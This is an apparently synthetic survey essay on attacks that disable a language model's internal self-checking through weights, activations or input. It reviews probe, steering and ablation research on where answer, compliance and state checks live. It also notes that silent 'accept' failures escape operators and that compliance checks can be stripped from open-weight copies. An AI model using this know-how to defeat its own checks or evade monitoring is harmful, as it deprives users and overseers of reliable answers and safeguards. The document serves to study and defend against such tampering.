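# Attacks on a model's internal state that disable its self-checking, and the defences against them

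## What is self-checking, and who could interfere with it?

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Much of this reasoning consists of checks, in which the model proposes an answer, compares it with the question, finds that something does not fit and tries again. Self-checking means any step, written out or hidden inside the computation, in which a model tests its own answer, reasoning or intended action.

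A model can learn to check its own work without being programmed to do so. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training an early version of its reasoning model with rewards only for a correct final answer and the right format. During training, the model's responses grew longer, and it began to verify and reflect on its work without being told to. At one point, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the same training, but it also began to reason at greater length and search more widely, so the gain does not show how much checking alone helped.

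A self-check is a computation like any other that the model performs, so someone who can alter that computation might disable the check and leave the rest of the model working. Feasibility depends on where the check runs, who can access it, and what happens when it fails.

### How a model computes its next word

A model's weights are the stored numbers, often billions of them, that define it after training, and they stay fixed while it runs. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes from each input, so they change from prompt to prompt.

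The computation passes through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the small models that Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, exposed to simulated hardware errors, has 28 layers and a stream 3,072 numbers wide. Each layer writes to the stream twice, as *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) sets out, once from its attention heads and once from its feed-forward part. If h is the stream, the update at layer ℓ is

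h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (feed-forward output).

Attention heads move information between positions. A head working on the current token weights each earlier token by importance and brings information forward from the important ones. The feed-forward part then transforms the information at each position separately. To check whether its latest result equals a number in the question, a model needs attention heads to fetch the number and the feed-forward part to turn a match into a tendency to write "correct".

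After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. This loop makes written self-checking possible, because the model can reread an earlier mistake on a later pass. It also lets errors spread, and *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes how one corrupted token, fed back in as input, can shift everything the model writes after it.

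### Probes, steering and ablation

Researchers study checks inside a model with three tools, and an attacker with the same access would have the same three.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's activations. It doesn't change the model. A successful probe shows that the information is present in those activations, but not that the model uses it.

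Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the stream before the change, v is a direction associated with some behaviour, and α sets the strength of the change. The later layers then process h' as if the model had produced it without intervention. The weights don't change. Many uses are benign. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards workplace values such as confidentiality and integrity, and counted the scenarios in which a model respected every relevant value. Adding steering to a prompt that listed the values raised the share of such scenarios from 67.4% to 69.6% in one model and from 60.5% to 72.6% in another. Steering can therefore change a model's behaviour, but the size of the effect varies a good deal between models.

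In ablation, researchers set a component's output to zero to see what the model does without it. If a behaviour disappears when they ablate that component but survives when they ablate others at random, it probably depended on that component. *Angular Steering* (2025) also describes directional ablation, which removes only the part of the activations along one direction and keeps the rest.

### Three things a model can check

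In the simplest kind of self-checking, a model checks its own answer. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. When asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model tries combinations and marks whether each one works. It computes 40 − 14 + 20 = 46 and writes "(not 28)". It rejects 34 and 74 in the same way, then reaches 40 × 14 / 20 = 28, writes "(this works)" and gives that as its answer.

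In the first attempt in the same transcript, the model calculates 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 instead of 6, but still correctly marks the result "(not 28)". The mark therefore shows only that the number the model wrote down differs from the target, not that the arithmetic is right. An error that happened to give 28 could have passed. Most real problems are even harder to check, because the prompt contains no target and the model has to judge an answer against what it learned in training.

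In a compliance check, the model considers whether it should do what the user wants at all. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training reasoning models on written safety rules so that they identify the relevant rule and reason about it before responding. However, in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that they could predict whether four open-weight models would eventually refuse before any visible reasoning took place. They used a probe trained on the activations at the first token of the chain of thought. It scored between 0.84 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of refusals from compliances. Turning the written reasoning on or off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts.

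An obviously harmful request needs no long thought, and Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision is not a fault in itself. But the model can complete the decisive part of a compliance check before it writes any reasoning, so reading the chain of thought may not show whether the check is still working.

The third possibility is a state check, in which the model detects that something is wrong with its own processing. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards irrelevant topics during ordinary tasks. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions, it began to write about standing and sitting, then said it had made a mistake and returned to probability. It restarted and improved in this way in 3.8% of responses, while the four smaller models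 did so in less than 1%. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for this ability more directly by injecting a concept into the activations of Claude models and asking them to report whether they noticed an injected thought. Under favourable settings, the best model detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

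A model may be good at checking arithmetic and very bad at noticing that someone has steered it, so evidence about one of these checks is weak evidence about the others. An altered answer check leads to wrong results, while an altered compliance check leads the model to give help that the developer meant to withhold. A state check matters mostly because it might detect tampering with the other two.

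### Three routes in

Someone can interfere with a model's self-checking through its weights, activations or input. Tampering means changing the weights or activations after the developer has finished the model.

Who can use each route depends mainly on who holds the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and Hadley (2026) adds in *Guardrails Under Test* that nobody can recall such a model once it is released. The operator of a provider-run model keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through a service. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) write in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering requires privileged "white-box" access, while ordinary users of a service can interact with the model only through text.

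| Route | How long the change lasts | Open-weight model | Provider-run model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the weights | Until someone restores the original weights | Anyone with a copy | The operator; an intruder or insider with access to the servers; customers of a fine-tuning service, within its limits; a hardware fault in memory |
| Changing the activations | Only while the interference continues, though its effects persist in the text already written | Anyone who runs a copy | The operator; an intruder or insider who controls the serving software; a hardware fault during computation |
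| Shifting the activations through the input | As long as the text stays in the model's context | Anyone who can put text in front of the model | Anyone who can put text in front of the model |

Fine-tuning, in the table's first row, means further training on selected data. Some providers sell it as a service, which lets customers influence a model's weights without seeing them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several published demonstrations of tampering used such services. Customers can therefore tamper with a model that the provider runs, though the provider can monitor the fine-tuning.

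Hardware faults appear twice because a flipped bit can corrupt either a stored weight or a value in mid-computation. Huang and colleagues simulated both in three open-weight models across thirteen tasks. They were concerned with accidental faults, such as those caused by a stray high-energy particle. Engineers call it fault injection when someone causes the error on purpose to make a device compute wrongly or skip a step.

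Nearly anyone can interfere through the model's input, including people who never talk to the model but whose web page or document ends up in its prompt. Every prompt changes the model's activations, so the relevant inputs are those that weaken a check. In the survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that input alone can make a reasoning model deliberate far too little or far too long.

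The two columns separate ways of accessing a model. Hadley points out that providers often host open-weight models too. A customer of such a host can reach the hosted service only through its inputs, but can also download the same weights and do anything to a private copy without affecting what other customers receive.

This affects who gets hurt. Someone who removes the compliance check from a private copy wants the model's help, and the victims are whoever that help harms. The same person has little reason to sabotage the answer check on a copy for personal use. Sabotaging the answer check makes sense when somebody else will rely on the answers, which can happen on a provider's server or when an altered open-weight model is passed on to others. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, and that a single contributor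 can slip in harmful behaviour that later users inherit.

### Silent and noisy failure

Engineers who study hardware errors classify the outcomes by their visible effects, and Chai and colleagues apply this scheme to language models. A fault may be masked, leaving the output unchanged; it may crash the program; or it may cause silent data corruption, in which the program finishes normally but returns a different output than it should have. Chai and colleagues count any changed token as silent corruption, even if the meaning stays the same.

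For self-checking, a narrower distinction between silent and noisy failures is more useful. In a silent failure, a wrong answer goes through as if it had passed the check, which corresponds to a check stuck on "accept". In a noisy failure, the model loops, rejects good answers or produces gibberish, which corresponds to a check stuck on "reject".

A check that accepts everything can be harder to notice than one that rejects everything. Suppose a model's attempts are right 70% of the time, and its check accepts every right answer and catches 90% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 attempts, 70 right and 3 wrong get through, so about 4% of accepted answers are wrong. If the check accepts everything, that error rate rises to 30%, and responses get shorter because the model no longer retries. To the operator this may look like an improvement. If the check rejects everything, the model keeps trying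 until it reaches its length limit, the bill goes up and somebody investigates. The operator can also catch this case automatically, by cutting off and restarting any response that runs too long.

Noisy failures still cost money and can put a service out of action, but a silent failure passes the error on to a person or program with no reason to doubt it. People are poorly placed to catch such errors. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, describes "automation bias", the tendency to trust an AI system's results without enough scrutiny, even when there are contradictions. A chain of thought that ends in "this works" probably makes the problem worse, because it looks like the scrutiny that the reader would otherwise have to supply.

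The same asymmetry holds for the other checks. Users complain when a model's compliance check sticks on "refuse", but people who wanted forbidden help don't complain when the model complies with everything. State checks usually raise no alarm even when there is something to report. Even in Lindsey's best case, about four in five injections went without a correct report, so an operator can learn very little from the absence of an alarm.

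Interference can cause obvious failures as well as silent ones. McKenzie and colleagues found that very strong steering made outputs degrade into repetition, which anyone would notice. When Lee and colleagues disabled the answer check in their puzzle model, it marked correct solutions as wrong and kept searching. They measured this obvious failure over 300 test cases. Steering the same model could also make it declare success on a puzzle it had not solved, but they give only individual examples of this silent failure, not a rate.

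## Where in a model does self-checking happen?

An attacker can disable a check and leave the rest of the model working only if the check depends on a few components that do little else. This can be true in a small model trained for one narrow task. The best example is Lee and colleagues' number-puzzle model. They chose the puzzle partly because they could guess in advance that a check would compare each attempt with the target in the prompt.

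### A check that depended on three attention heads

Lee and colleagues used a model with three billion weights. Rewarding it for correct answers made its output very uniform, with a verdict in fixed words after every attempt. This let the researchers examine the activations just before each verdict. A probe on those activations distinguished solved attempts from unsolved ones with more than 90% accuracy in most layers.

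The probe can read the verdict almost everywhere in the model, so it gives little indication of where the verdict is produced. Late in the computation, the researchers found feed-forward units that push the model towards particular words. Some promote "success", "yes" or "exactly", and others promote words for failure, many of them Chinese. They also found that 33 of the 576 attention heads, mostly earlier in the computation, attend to the target number when an attempt reaches it. These heads seem to detect a match with the target, which activates the "success" units and makes the model likely to continue with "this works".

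The test used 300 puzzles that the model had solved and recognised as solved. Disabling the "success" units, fewer than 1% of all feed-forward units, made the model less certain, but it still marked right answers as right. Disabling the 33 heads made it reject right answers almost every time. Disabling just 3 of them had the same effect, and most of the "success" units then dropped to around zero or below.

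The three heads are about half a percent of the total, but they aren't the only heads involved in the check. When Lee and colleagues selected heads by other criteria, they found other, overlapping sets that could also be used to disable it, including one of 8 heads and one of 17. They describe the three heads as a critical component of a possibly larger circuit. A defender would have to protect every set that can be used to disable the check.

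The direction of the failure matters more than the count. Deleting parts of this check leaves the model stuck on "reject". Lee and colleagues say the model keeps searching indefinitely after it rejects an answer, although they stopped each test run after 100 tokens. This failure is easy to notice, and it fits the mechanism, because without a signal that the numbers match, the model behaves as it does after any unsuccessful attempt.

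To make the model accept a wrong answer, someone has to add a false signal of a match. Lee and colleagues tried this in the three steering examples they printed. In one, the steered model reached 52 for a target of 46, declared that it had found the solution and submitted it. In another, it accepted 66 for a target of 68. In the third, it reached 52 for a target of 74 and wrote "Indeed", but then kept looking.

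In *The Validation Gap* (2025), Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues found a similarly compact check in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. They gave the models short word problems with worked solutions and asked whether each solution was valid. A faulty solution might state that 5 + 8 = 16 and conclude that Jane has 13 apples. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections between a model's components were enough to reproduce its verdicts. The central components were attention heads that compare the digits of the calculated result with those of the final answer, 16 and 13 in this example.

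A check like that tests whether a solution agrees with itself, so it misses a repeated error. When the solution stated that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane therefore has 16 apples, one of the 1.5-billion-weight models caught the mistake only about 12% of the time. All four models could do the addition perfectly, but they compared the digits before they had finished working out the correct sum. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied the later result back to an earlier stage, detection in the same model improved by around 81 percentage points.

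The small circuit that Bertolazzi and colleagues found is weaker evidence of a vulnerable check than the puzzle model's three heads. It was sufficient to reproduce the behaviour, but an attacker needs components that are necessary for it. The model could contain a second circuit that takes over when the first fails, and Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find every relevant part.

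### The same puzzle in a general model

Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment on the model as it was before any training on the puzzle. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model could solve puzzles in the same format. Disabling the heads that attend to the target again broke the check nearly every time, counting cases in which the model recovered afterwards. Disabling the three critical heads had a weaker effect than in the trained model. The researchers suspect that training strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in a few heads. If so, the trained model's check depends on so few heads largely because that one model was trained on one puzzle.

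The researchers then tried a general reasoning model with 14 billion weights, which DeepSeek had "distilled" by training a smaller model on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Disrupting the check in this model involved 351 of its 1,920 heads, or 18%. Even then, the model mostly recovered. It would mark a correct attempt as wrong, write "Wait", redo the sum and accept the answer.

Selecting fewer heads made the check fail outright in only 0.4% of cases, and in another 25% the model failed at first and then corrected itself. Selecting more heads often made the model abandon the puzzle's format. None of the settings Lee and colleagues report for this model removed the check cleanly.

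A better search might find a smaller set than the 351 reported. The two models also differ in size and training, and one learned the format from thousands of puzzles while the other saw five examples, so it isn't clear which difference makes the larger model more robust.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) offers a little evidence on the effect of size alone, since it compares two distilled models from the same family. Disabling 5 to 10 heads associated with reasoning lowered the 1.5-billion-weight model's scores on all four tests, by 1.5 to 10 points. The same procedure in the 7-billion-weight model lowered one score and raised three. One of those rose by 13 points, which suggests that the tests are noisy. The results fit the idea that larger models have more spare capacity, but the experiment concerns reasoning in general, so it doesn't show that this applies to self-checking.

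### Errors that a model corrects without mentioning them

General models can also correct an error without acknowledging it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic mistake near the start of a model's chain of thought and let it continue. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. With "3 + 4 = 6" planted in its reasoning, a distilled model with 32 billion weights calculated that she sold ten eggs for $20. In the answer that followed the reasoning, it added 3 and 4 to get 7 and gave the correct total of $18, without mentioning the change.

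On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, three distilled models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights recovered silently from the inserted error in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected it in their written reasoning in fewer than 6%. On the harder competition problems of MATH500, they recovered silently in 41% to 59% of cases. A fourth model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, made the correction in its written reasoning in 43% of cases on GSM8K and recovered silently in another 20%. When no error was inserted, silent recovery occurred in under 2% of all runs.

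Phan and colleagues call this a "hidden critique ability", and they considered two simpler explanations. The first, that the models had memorised the answers to well-known test problems, can't explain much of the effect, because the three distilled models still recovered in 69% to 72% of cases when the researchers rewrote the problems with new numbers and names.

The other possibility is that the model ignores its reasoning and solves the problem again. To test this, the question was hidden, leaving only the corrupted reasoning, and the distilled models still recovered in 41% to 67% of the school problems. I find this less convincing as a refutation, because the reasoning text still contains the numbers.

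In the eggs example, the model adds 3 and 4 again. The recovery rate also rose, to between 67% and 80%, when the researchers ended the reasoning straight after the wrong sum. A model that redoes the arithmetic while writing its answer would produce all these results without detecting any error. The second calculation would still protect the answer, but there might be no separate error detector to switch off.

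The activations give mixed evidence on this. Phan and colleagues found that a single direction separated silent recoveries from ordinary correct runs almost perfectly. But only the recoveries contain corrupted reasoning, so the direction might have reflected corruption rather than recovery. To check, the researchers applied the same probe to runs with an inserted error and a wrong final answer. A probe that responded only to recovery would have rejected nearly all of these runs, but this one labelled 64% to 68% of them as recoveries. The researchers consider this close enough to chance to show that the probe doesn't merely detect corruption. The probe seems to detect some of both. A new probe trained only on corrupted runs distinguished recovered from unrecovered runs well, so the activations do contain some information about recovery itself.

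Steering provides firmer evidence, because it changes what the model does. On the school problems with inserted errors, Qwen3-4B reached the right answer 77% of the time. Steering along the direction raised this to nearly 90%, and steering against it lowered it to slightly above 50%. Steering against the direction therefore weakens the model's ability to recover but doesn't remove it. Unlike the ablation in the puzzle model, it causes a measured increase in silent failures, which are wrong answers with nothing to mark them.

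Phan and colleagues also asked the models to find the first wrong step in somebody else's solution, or to report that there was none. Steering against the direction lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 5.1 percentage points across four models and two benchmarks. Some of that drop may come from general disturbance, because on one benchmark the 8-billion-parameter model lost 5.1 points with this steering and 5.0 with a comparison vector made from the word "wrong".

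The two biggest models lost much more accuracy when the direction came from harder mathematics. The table shows accuracy on the competition-level parts of one benchmark and how it changed under negative steering.

| Model | Accuracy without steering | Change, direction from school problems | Change, direction from harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.5% | −5.1 points | −4.9 points |
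| Distilled, 8 billion weights | 45.2% | −3.6 points | −8.0 points |
| Distilled, 14 billion weights | 65.2% | −1.6 points | −16.2 points |
| Distilled, 32 billion weights | 67.7% | −2.1 points | −20.2 points |

The 14-billion-weight model in this table is the one in which Lee and colleagues had to disable 351 heads. The tasks differ, so the results don't conflict, but together they suggest that redundancy among heads is only a partial defence. A check spread over hundreds of heads is hard to remove head by head, but it may still be fairly easy to shift in one direction, because all the heads write to the same residual stream and a vector added to that stream can offset the combined contribution of many of them.

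### What a probe for correctness reads

If a model's activations show whether its answer is right, a defender could use a probe as an alarm that doesn't depend on the written reasoning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether activations show this in six reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights (*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, 2025). A long chain of thought usually contains several intermediate answers. At the end of each one, their probe read the activations and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

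They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 again means guessing. On problems like those in their training data, the probes mostly scored above 0.7. The best result, above 0.9, came from a model with 32 billion weights on AIME problems, though that test contained only 104 intermediate answers. The probes' estimates were also well calibrated in most cases, so answers given an 80% chance of being right were right about 80% of the time. The signal was much weaker in a comparable model without reasoning training.

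The probes transferred unevenly to other subjects. In an 8-billion-weight model, a probe trained on school mathematics scored 0.56 on logic puzzles, hardly better than guessing, although a probe trained on the puzzles themselves scored only 0.67. A probe trained on logic still ranked mathematical answers fairly well, at 0.74 to 0.81, but its probability estimates became unreliable. An operator probably couldn't rely on one probe for every subject.

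Zhang and colleagues also showed that a model may fail to use information it has. Without intervention, the model kept rechecking answers that the probe, a simple classifier, could already identify as correct. When the researchers stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe's estimated chance of a correct answer exceeded 85%, token use fell by 24% and accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.6% to 88.2%.

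*COMPASS* (2026) reports a similar gap among attention heads. Probes can read correctness from several heads, but changing the activations alters the model's answer in only a few of them. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide for attackers and defenders trying to locate where the model checks itself.

Much of the signal that a probe detects also seems to be available in the model's written text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a classifier that saw only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model wrote sentences about verifying or backtracking. In Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, the probe scored 0.81 on both, while the text classifier scored 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger. Both leads were below 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance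 as evidence that a probe was using information in the activations. Adding the probe's score to the text features did improve the prediction, so the activations seem to add a little information.

The same probe was bad at detecting the failures that matter most for self-checking. Subhnil and colleagues had the models continue failed attempts many times from different points, to see when a correct answer stopped being reachable. Sometimes a single step, such as a sign error, had ruined an attempt that was going well. At the end of 81% of these attempts, the probe for the larger model still rated the answer as more likely right than wrong. No single probe located the step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the attempt.

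*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a more favourable case, in a model that runs its activations through the same layers repeatedly. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, a probe on its activations predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with a score of 0.758. A classifier based on the words of the prompt and reasoning scored 0.641, and simple surface features scored 0.515. A stronger text-based predictor did about as well as the probe when comparing different questions, but the probe kept some advantage when comparing two answers to the same question, where the question's difficulty can't help the prediction.

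Larger models may give clearer signals. Zhang and colleagues found that probes generally worked better on larger models. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports that the average squared error of a probe's predictions fell from 0.157 in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights to 0.121 in one with 14 billion. Part of that improvement could be because the larger model is right more often, which makes its results easier to predict. The largest model in any of these probe studies has 70 billion weights, so the evidence for frontier models is indirect.

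Probes can also predict what will happen to an error. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered a step in the written solutions of a distilled model with 7 billion weights. A probe then predicted with 89.4% accuracy whether the error would carry through, and with 74.6% accuracy whether the model would bypass the altered step. An operator might find such a forecast more useful than a general correctness score, because it bears directly on whether the model's own check will work.

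### Several ways to start a correction

A model that detects a problem still has to act on it, usually by backtracking, which means dropping its current approach and trying another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations of a distilled model with 8 billion weights that makes it backtrack. Almost the same direction exists in the base model DeepSeek built it from, but steering the base model along it doesn't cause backtracking. Reasoning training apparently connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

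The direction is a poor predictor of when the model backtracks on its own. It is often present when the model does not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues conclude that it is probably one of several triggers. Their experiment shows that the direction can start a correction, but not whether removing it would stop corrections.

Other studies have found signals that come before the visible correction. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) identifies features (patterns of activation that researchers can isolate and adjust) that predict the word "wait" and influence how the reasoning continues. The full circuit connecting these features remains unknown. McKenzie and colleagues recorded a 70-billion-weight model recovering from steering, and found that features associated with self-correction were active well before the model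 wrote that anything was wrong.

The clearest evidence for separate triggers comes from *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), which showed models the same error either as the user's text or as their own. The two cases differ along a consistent direction in the activations. Steering towards the "user's text" side made two non-reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, correct more of their own errors. Appending the word "Wait" did too, but it hardly moved the activations along that direction. Tsui infers that at least two nearly independent mechanisms can start a correction. Suppressing one might leave the other working, although the experiment didn't test that.

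A check can also depend partly on the text the model has written. *Thought Anchors* (2025) follows one model through a problem. The model first proposed an answer of 20 bits, then decided in sentence 12 to recheck it. About thirty sentences later it reached 19 bits by another method. It then went over its arithmetic, returned to the conflict in sentence 65 and explained in sentence 66 why 20 was wrong. *Thought Anchors* traced these links by blocking the model's attention to individual sentences and measuring which later sentences changed. The check depended on both written results remaining available to compare, and on whatever components compared them.

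Something similar probably explains how the 14-billion-weight model recovered in the puzzle experiment. Its first comparison failed and it gave a wrong verdict, but the attempt and the target were both still in the text, and on a later pass the model compared them again correctly. The small puzzle model also had both in its text, but with three heads disabled it kept rejecting correct answers.

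## How much does a model lose without its self-checks?

On mathematics tests, a reasoning model that skips most of its written checks produces somewhat shorter responses and gets slightly more of them wrong. This evidence comes mainly from several groups that tried to reduce computing costs by suppressing checks that only confirm what a model has already worked out. They weren't studying attacks, but their results give a rough measure of what an attacker would gain by suppressing the same checks.

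### Suppressing written checks

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first used GPT-5 to label every step that four reasoning models wrote on sets of maths problems. Often a third or more of the steps were reflections, in which the model comments on its own reasoning. Some reflections were "rethinks", where the model changes its approach, and others were "rechecks", where it goes over a result it already has. In Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up about 40% to 58% of reflections. Between 85% and 95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

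The models didn't reflect more when the problems were harder. All of them reflected most on MATH500, which is easier than AIME.

Useful checks may be more common than those figures suggest. Long and colleagues also collected about 10,000 rechecks on older competition problems, and GPT-5 marked roughly 30% of them as having found or fixed an error. Unless the researchers deliberately included extra useful rechecks, the share that are useful must vary a lot between sets of problems.

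They then trained a small classifier to recognise the start of a recheck. In one version, they interrupted every recheck it recognised and told the model to move on. In a selective version, they interrupted only if similar checks had nearly always proved unnecessary. The table shows the average changes over five sets of maths problems.

| Model | Length, all rechecks interrupted | Accuracy | Length, selective | Accuracy |
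|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −11.4% | −1.4 points | −8.6% | +0.5 points |
| Distilled, 7 billion weights | −11.0% | −2.5 points | −7.8% | −0.9 points |
| QwQ-32B | −12.7% | −1.7 points | −8.9% | +0.6 points |

The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 20.3% for the selective method, but in the detailed results that figure is for full suppression. The selective method saved at most 16.8%.

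The largest loss from full suppression was 4.4 points, for QwQ-32B on the 2025 AIME. That is just over one of the contest's 30 problems.

A small fall in accuracy can be a large rise in errors when a model is nearly always right. On MATH500, full suppression raised QwQ-32B's share of wrong answers from 3.0% to 4.4%, an increase of almost half. This is only seven more wrong answers out of 500, so some of the increase may be due to chance. The distilled model's errors rose from 9.4% to 12.8% on the same test.

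Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, used a simpler method. They noticed that after a correct step, neither checking nor carrying on is clearly more likely in many cases, so they made the model less likely to write "wait" then. At the settings they highlight for five models, responses became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter and average accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points. The strongest suppression lowered accuracy by about a point in three of the models.

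On graduate-level science questions, four models stayed within 1.2 points of their normal scores at the same settings, while a distilled model with 7 billion weights lost 4.4 points. That drop was probably noise, because the model scored normally under even stronger suppression.

These experiments likely understate what a model would lose if all its self-checks failed. Long and colleagues did not block rethinks, and their models sometimes tried to restart a check after an interruption. Liu and colleagues' models could still begin a correction with another word. Neither method targets hidden checking, such as the silent recoveries that Phan and colleagues found. Long and colleagues also cite a harsher method that ends the reasoning at the first candidate answer. It shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 30% and lowered its score by 3.8 points, though some of that loss probably came from cutting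 off rethinks.

### Why checks matter more in longer tasks

Even a poor check can be valuable when a task has many steps. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, worked out when checking helps in a simplified model of reasoning. The model proposes a step, checks it and tries again if the check rejects it. Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right, r the chance that the check rejects a right step, and a the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Among the steps that get through, the share that are right is

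p = μ(1 − r) / [μ(1 − r) + (1 − μ)a]

This is higher than μ whenever r + a is less than 1, so any check that beats random guessing helps. If one wrong step ruins the result, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ with the check and μⁿ without it.

Suppose that 98% of proposed steps are right, and that the check misses half of the wrong steps and rejects a tenth of the right ones. The check raises the chance of success from 82% to 89% over 10 steps, and from 36% to 57% over 50 steps. If the check gets stuck on "accept", the chance over 50 steps falls back to 36%, and if it gets stuck on "reject", the model never finishes.

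The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to be right as the first. But a model that has just made a mistake may well repeat it, and Yu and colleagues show that the check must then be more accurate to be worth having.

The researchers tested the idea on very small transformers, with 1, 4 and 16 million weights, trained from scratch to do multiplication and Sudoku. On the harder problems of the kinds seen in training, retrying rejected steps raised accuracy in the two larger sizes. It didn't help the smallest models, one of which rejected too many correct steps. Learning to check also made the two smaller sizes markedly better at multiplication, even with the checks off during the test. Disabling a check after training would therefore leave some of its benefit in place.

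Checks also helped more when errors were easy to detect. Going back several steps after a failure helped in Sudoku, where a bad move often visibly breaks a rule. It did not help in multiplication, where the model can find an earlier mistake only by redoing the calculation.

Reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that produced DeepSeek-R1's checks, made these small models' checks more lenient, so they rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limit on the number of steps in training, because rejecting correct work uses up steps. If large reasoning models learn in the same way, their checks may already be biased towards accepting steps. However, these models are weak evidence for that because they are so small and were trained without any language.

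### The errors that models miss in their own work

An attacker gains little by disabling a check that rarely catches a model's real mistakes. In Phan and colleagues' unmodified runs, the 8-billion-weight distilled model finished its reasoning with a wrong result on 17.5% of school problems. It corrected about one in nine of these wrong results in its final answer, or 1.9% of all runs. In every other combination of model and test, the model made such corrections in at most 0.5% of runs.

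These figures leave out mistakes that the models fixed before they finished reasoning, so they measure only recovery after that point. The contrast with inserted errors is still large, since the distilled models silently recovered from more than half of the inserted errors in school problems.

The gap may arise partly because a model can easily redo a sum that contains a planted error, whereas its own mistakes come from something it finds difficult. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a similar gap after training models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights to notice and correct planted errors. They tested the models on new planted errors and on natural errors made by versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. One model recognised 94% of planted errors in Sudoku but only 8% of natural ones. Another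 recognised 83% of planted errors in multiplication and 20% of natural ones.

The planted errors were realistic. In multiplication, the method that produced them could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of natural errors. The models had seen these kinds of mistake in training but didn't reliably recognise them where they naturally occurred. In multiplication, the model that did best on natural errors recognised 78% of them but corrected only 40%, and it often repeated the original mistake.

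Models can also miss an error because it appears in their own output. Tsui calls this the "self-correction blind spot". In one example, a model is asked for 1 + 1. If the user's message gives the answer as 3, the model corrects it. If the same answer appears as the model's own reply, the model simply stops. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own output) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

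A value of 0 means the model does equally well in both cases, and a value of 1 means it never recovers from the error in its own output. The average across 14 non-reasoning models was 0.645.

Reasoning models have a much smaller blind spot, and a distilled model with 70 billion weights did slightly better on its own errors in two of three tests. Tsui traces the difference to training data. A typical example in ordinary training sets contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while a typical example contains 30 in one reasoning set and 170 in another. Further training on only 5,306 reasoning examples reduced one 8-billion-weight model's blind spot by 76%.

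Tsui planted errors in Qwen3-32B's own output and tested the same weights with reasoning on and off. The model reached the right answer 89.4% of the time with reasoning on, but only 4.5% with it off. Switching reasoning off removes much more than checking, but most of the loss seems to come from the model failing to start a correction. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error and left reasoning off, accuracy rose to 79.3%.

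These figures also come from planted errors. When Tsui took natural errors that models had left uncorrected and presented them as someone else's work, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the ability to catch the rest, or they may have missed them for another reason.

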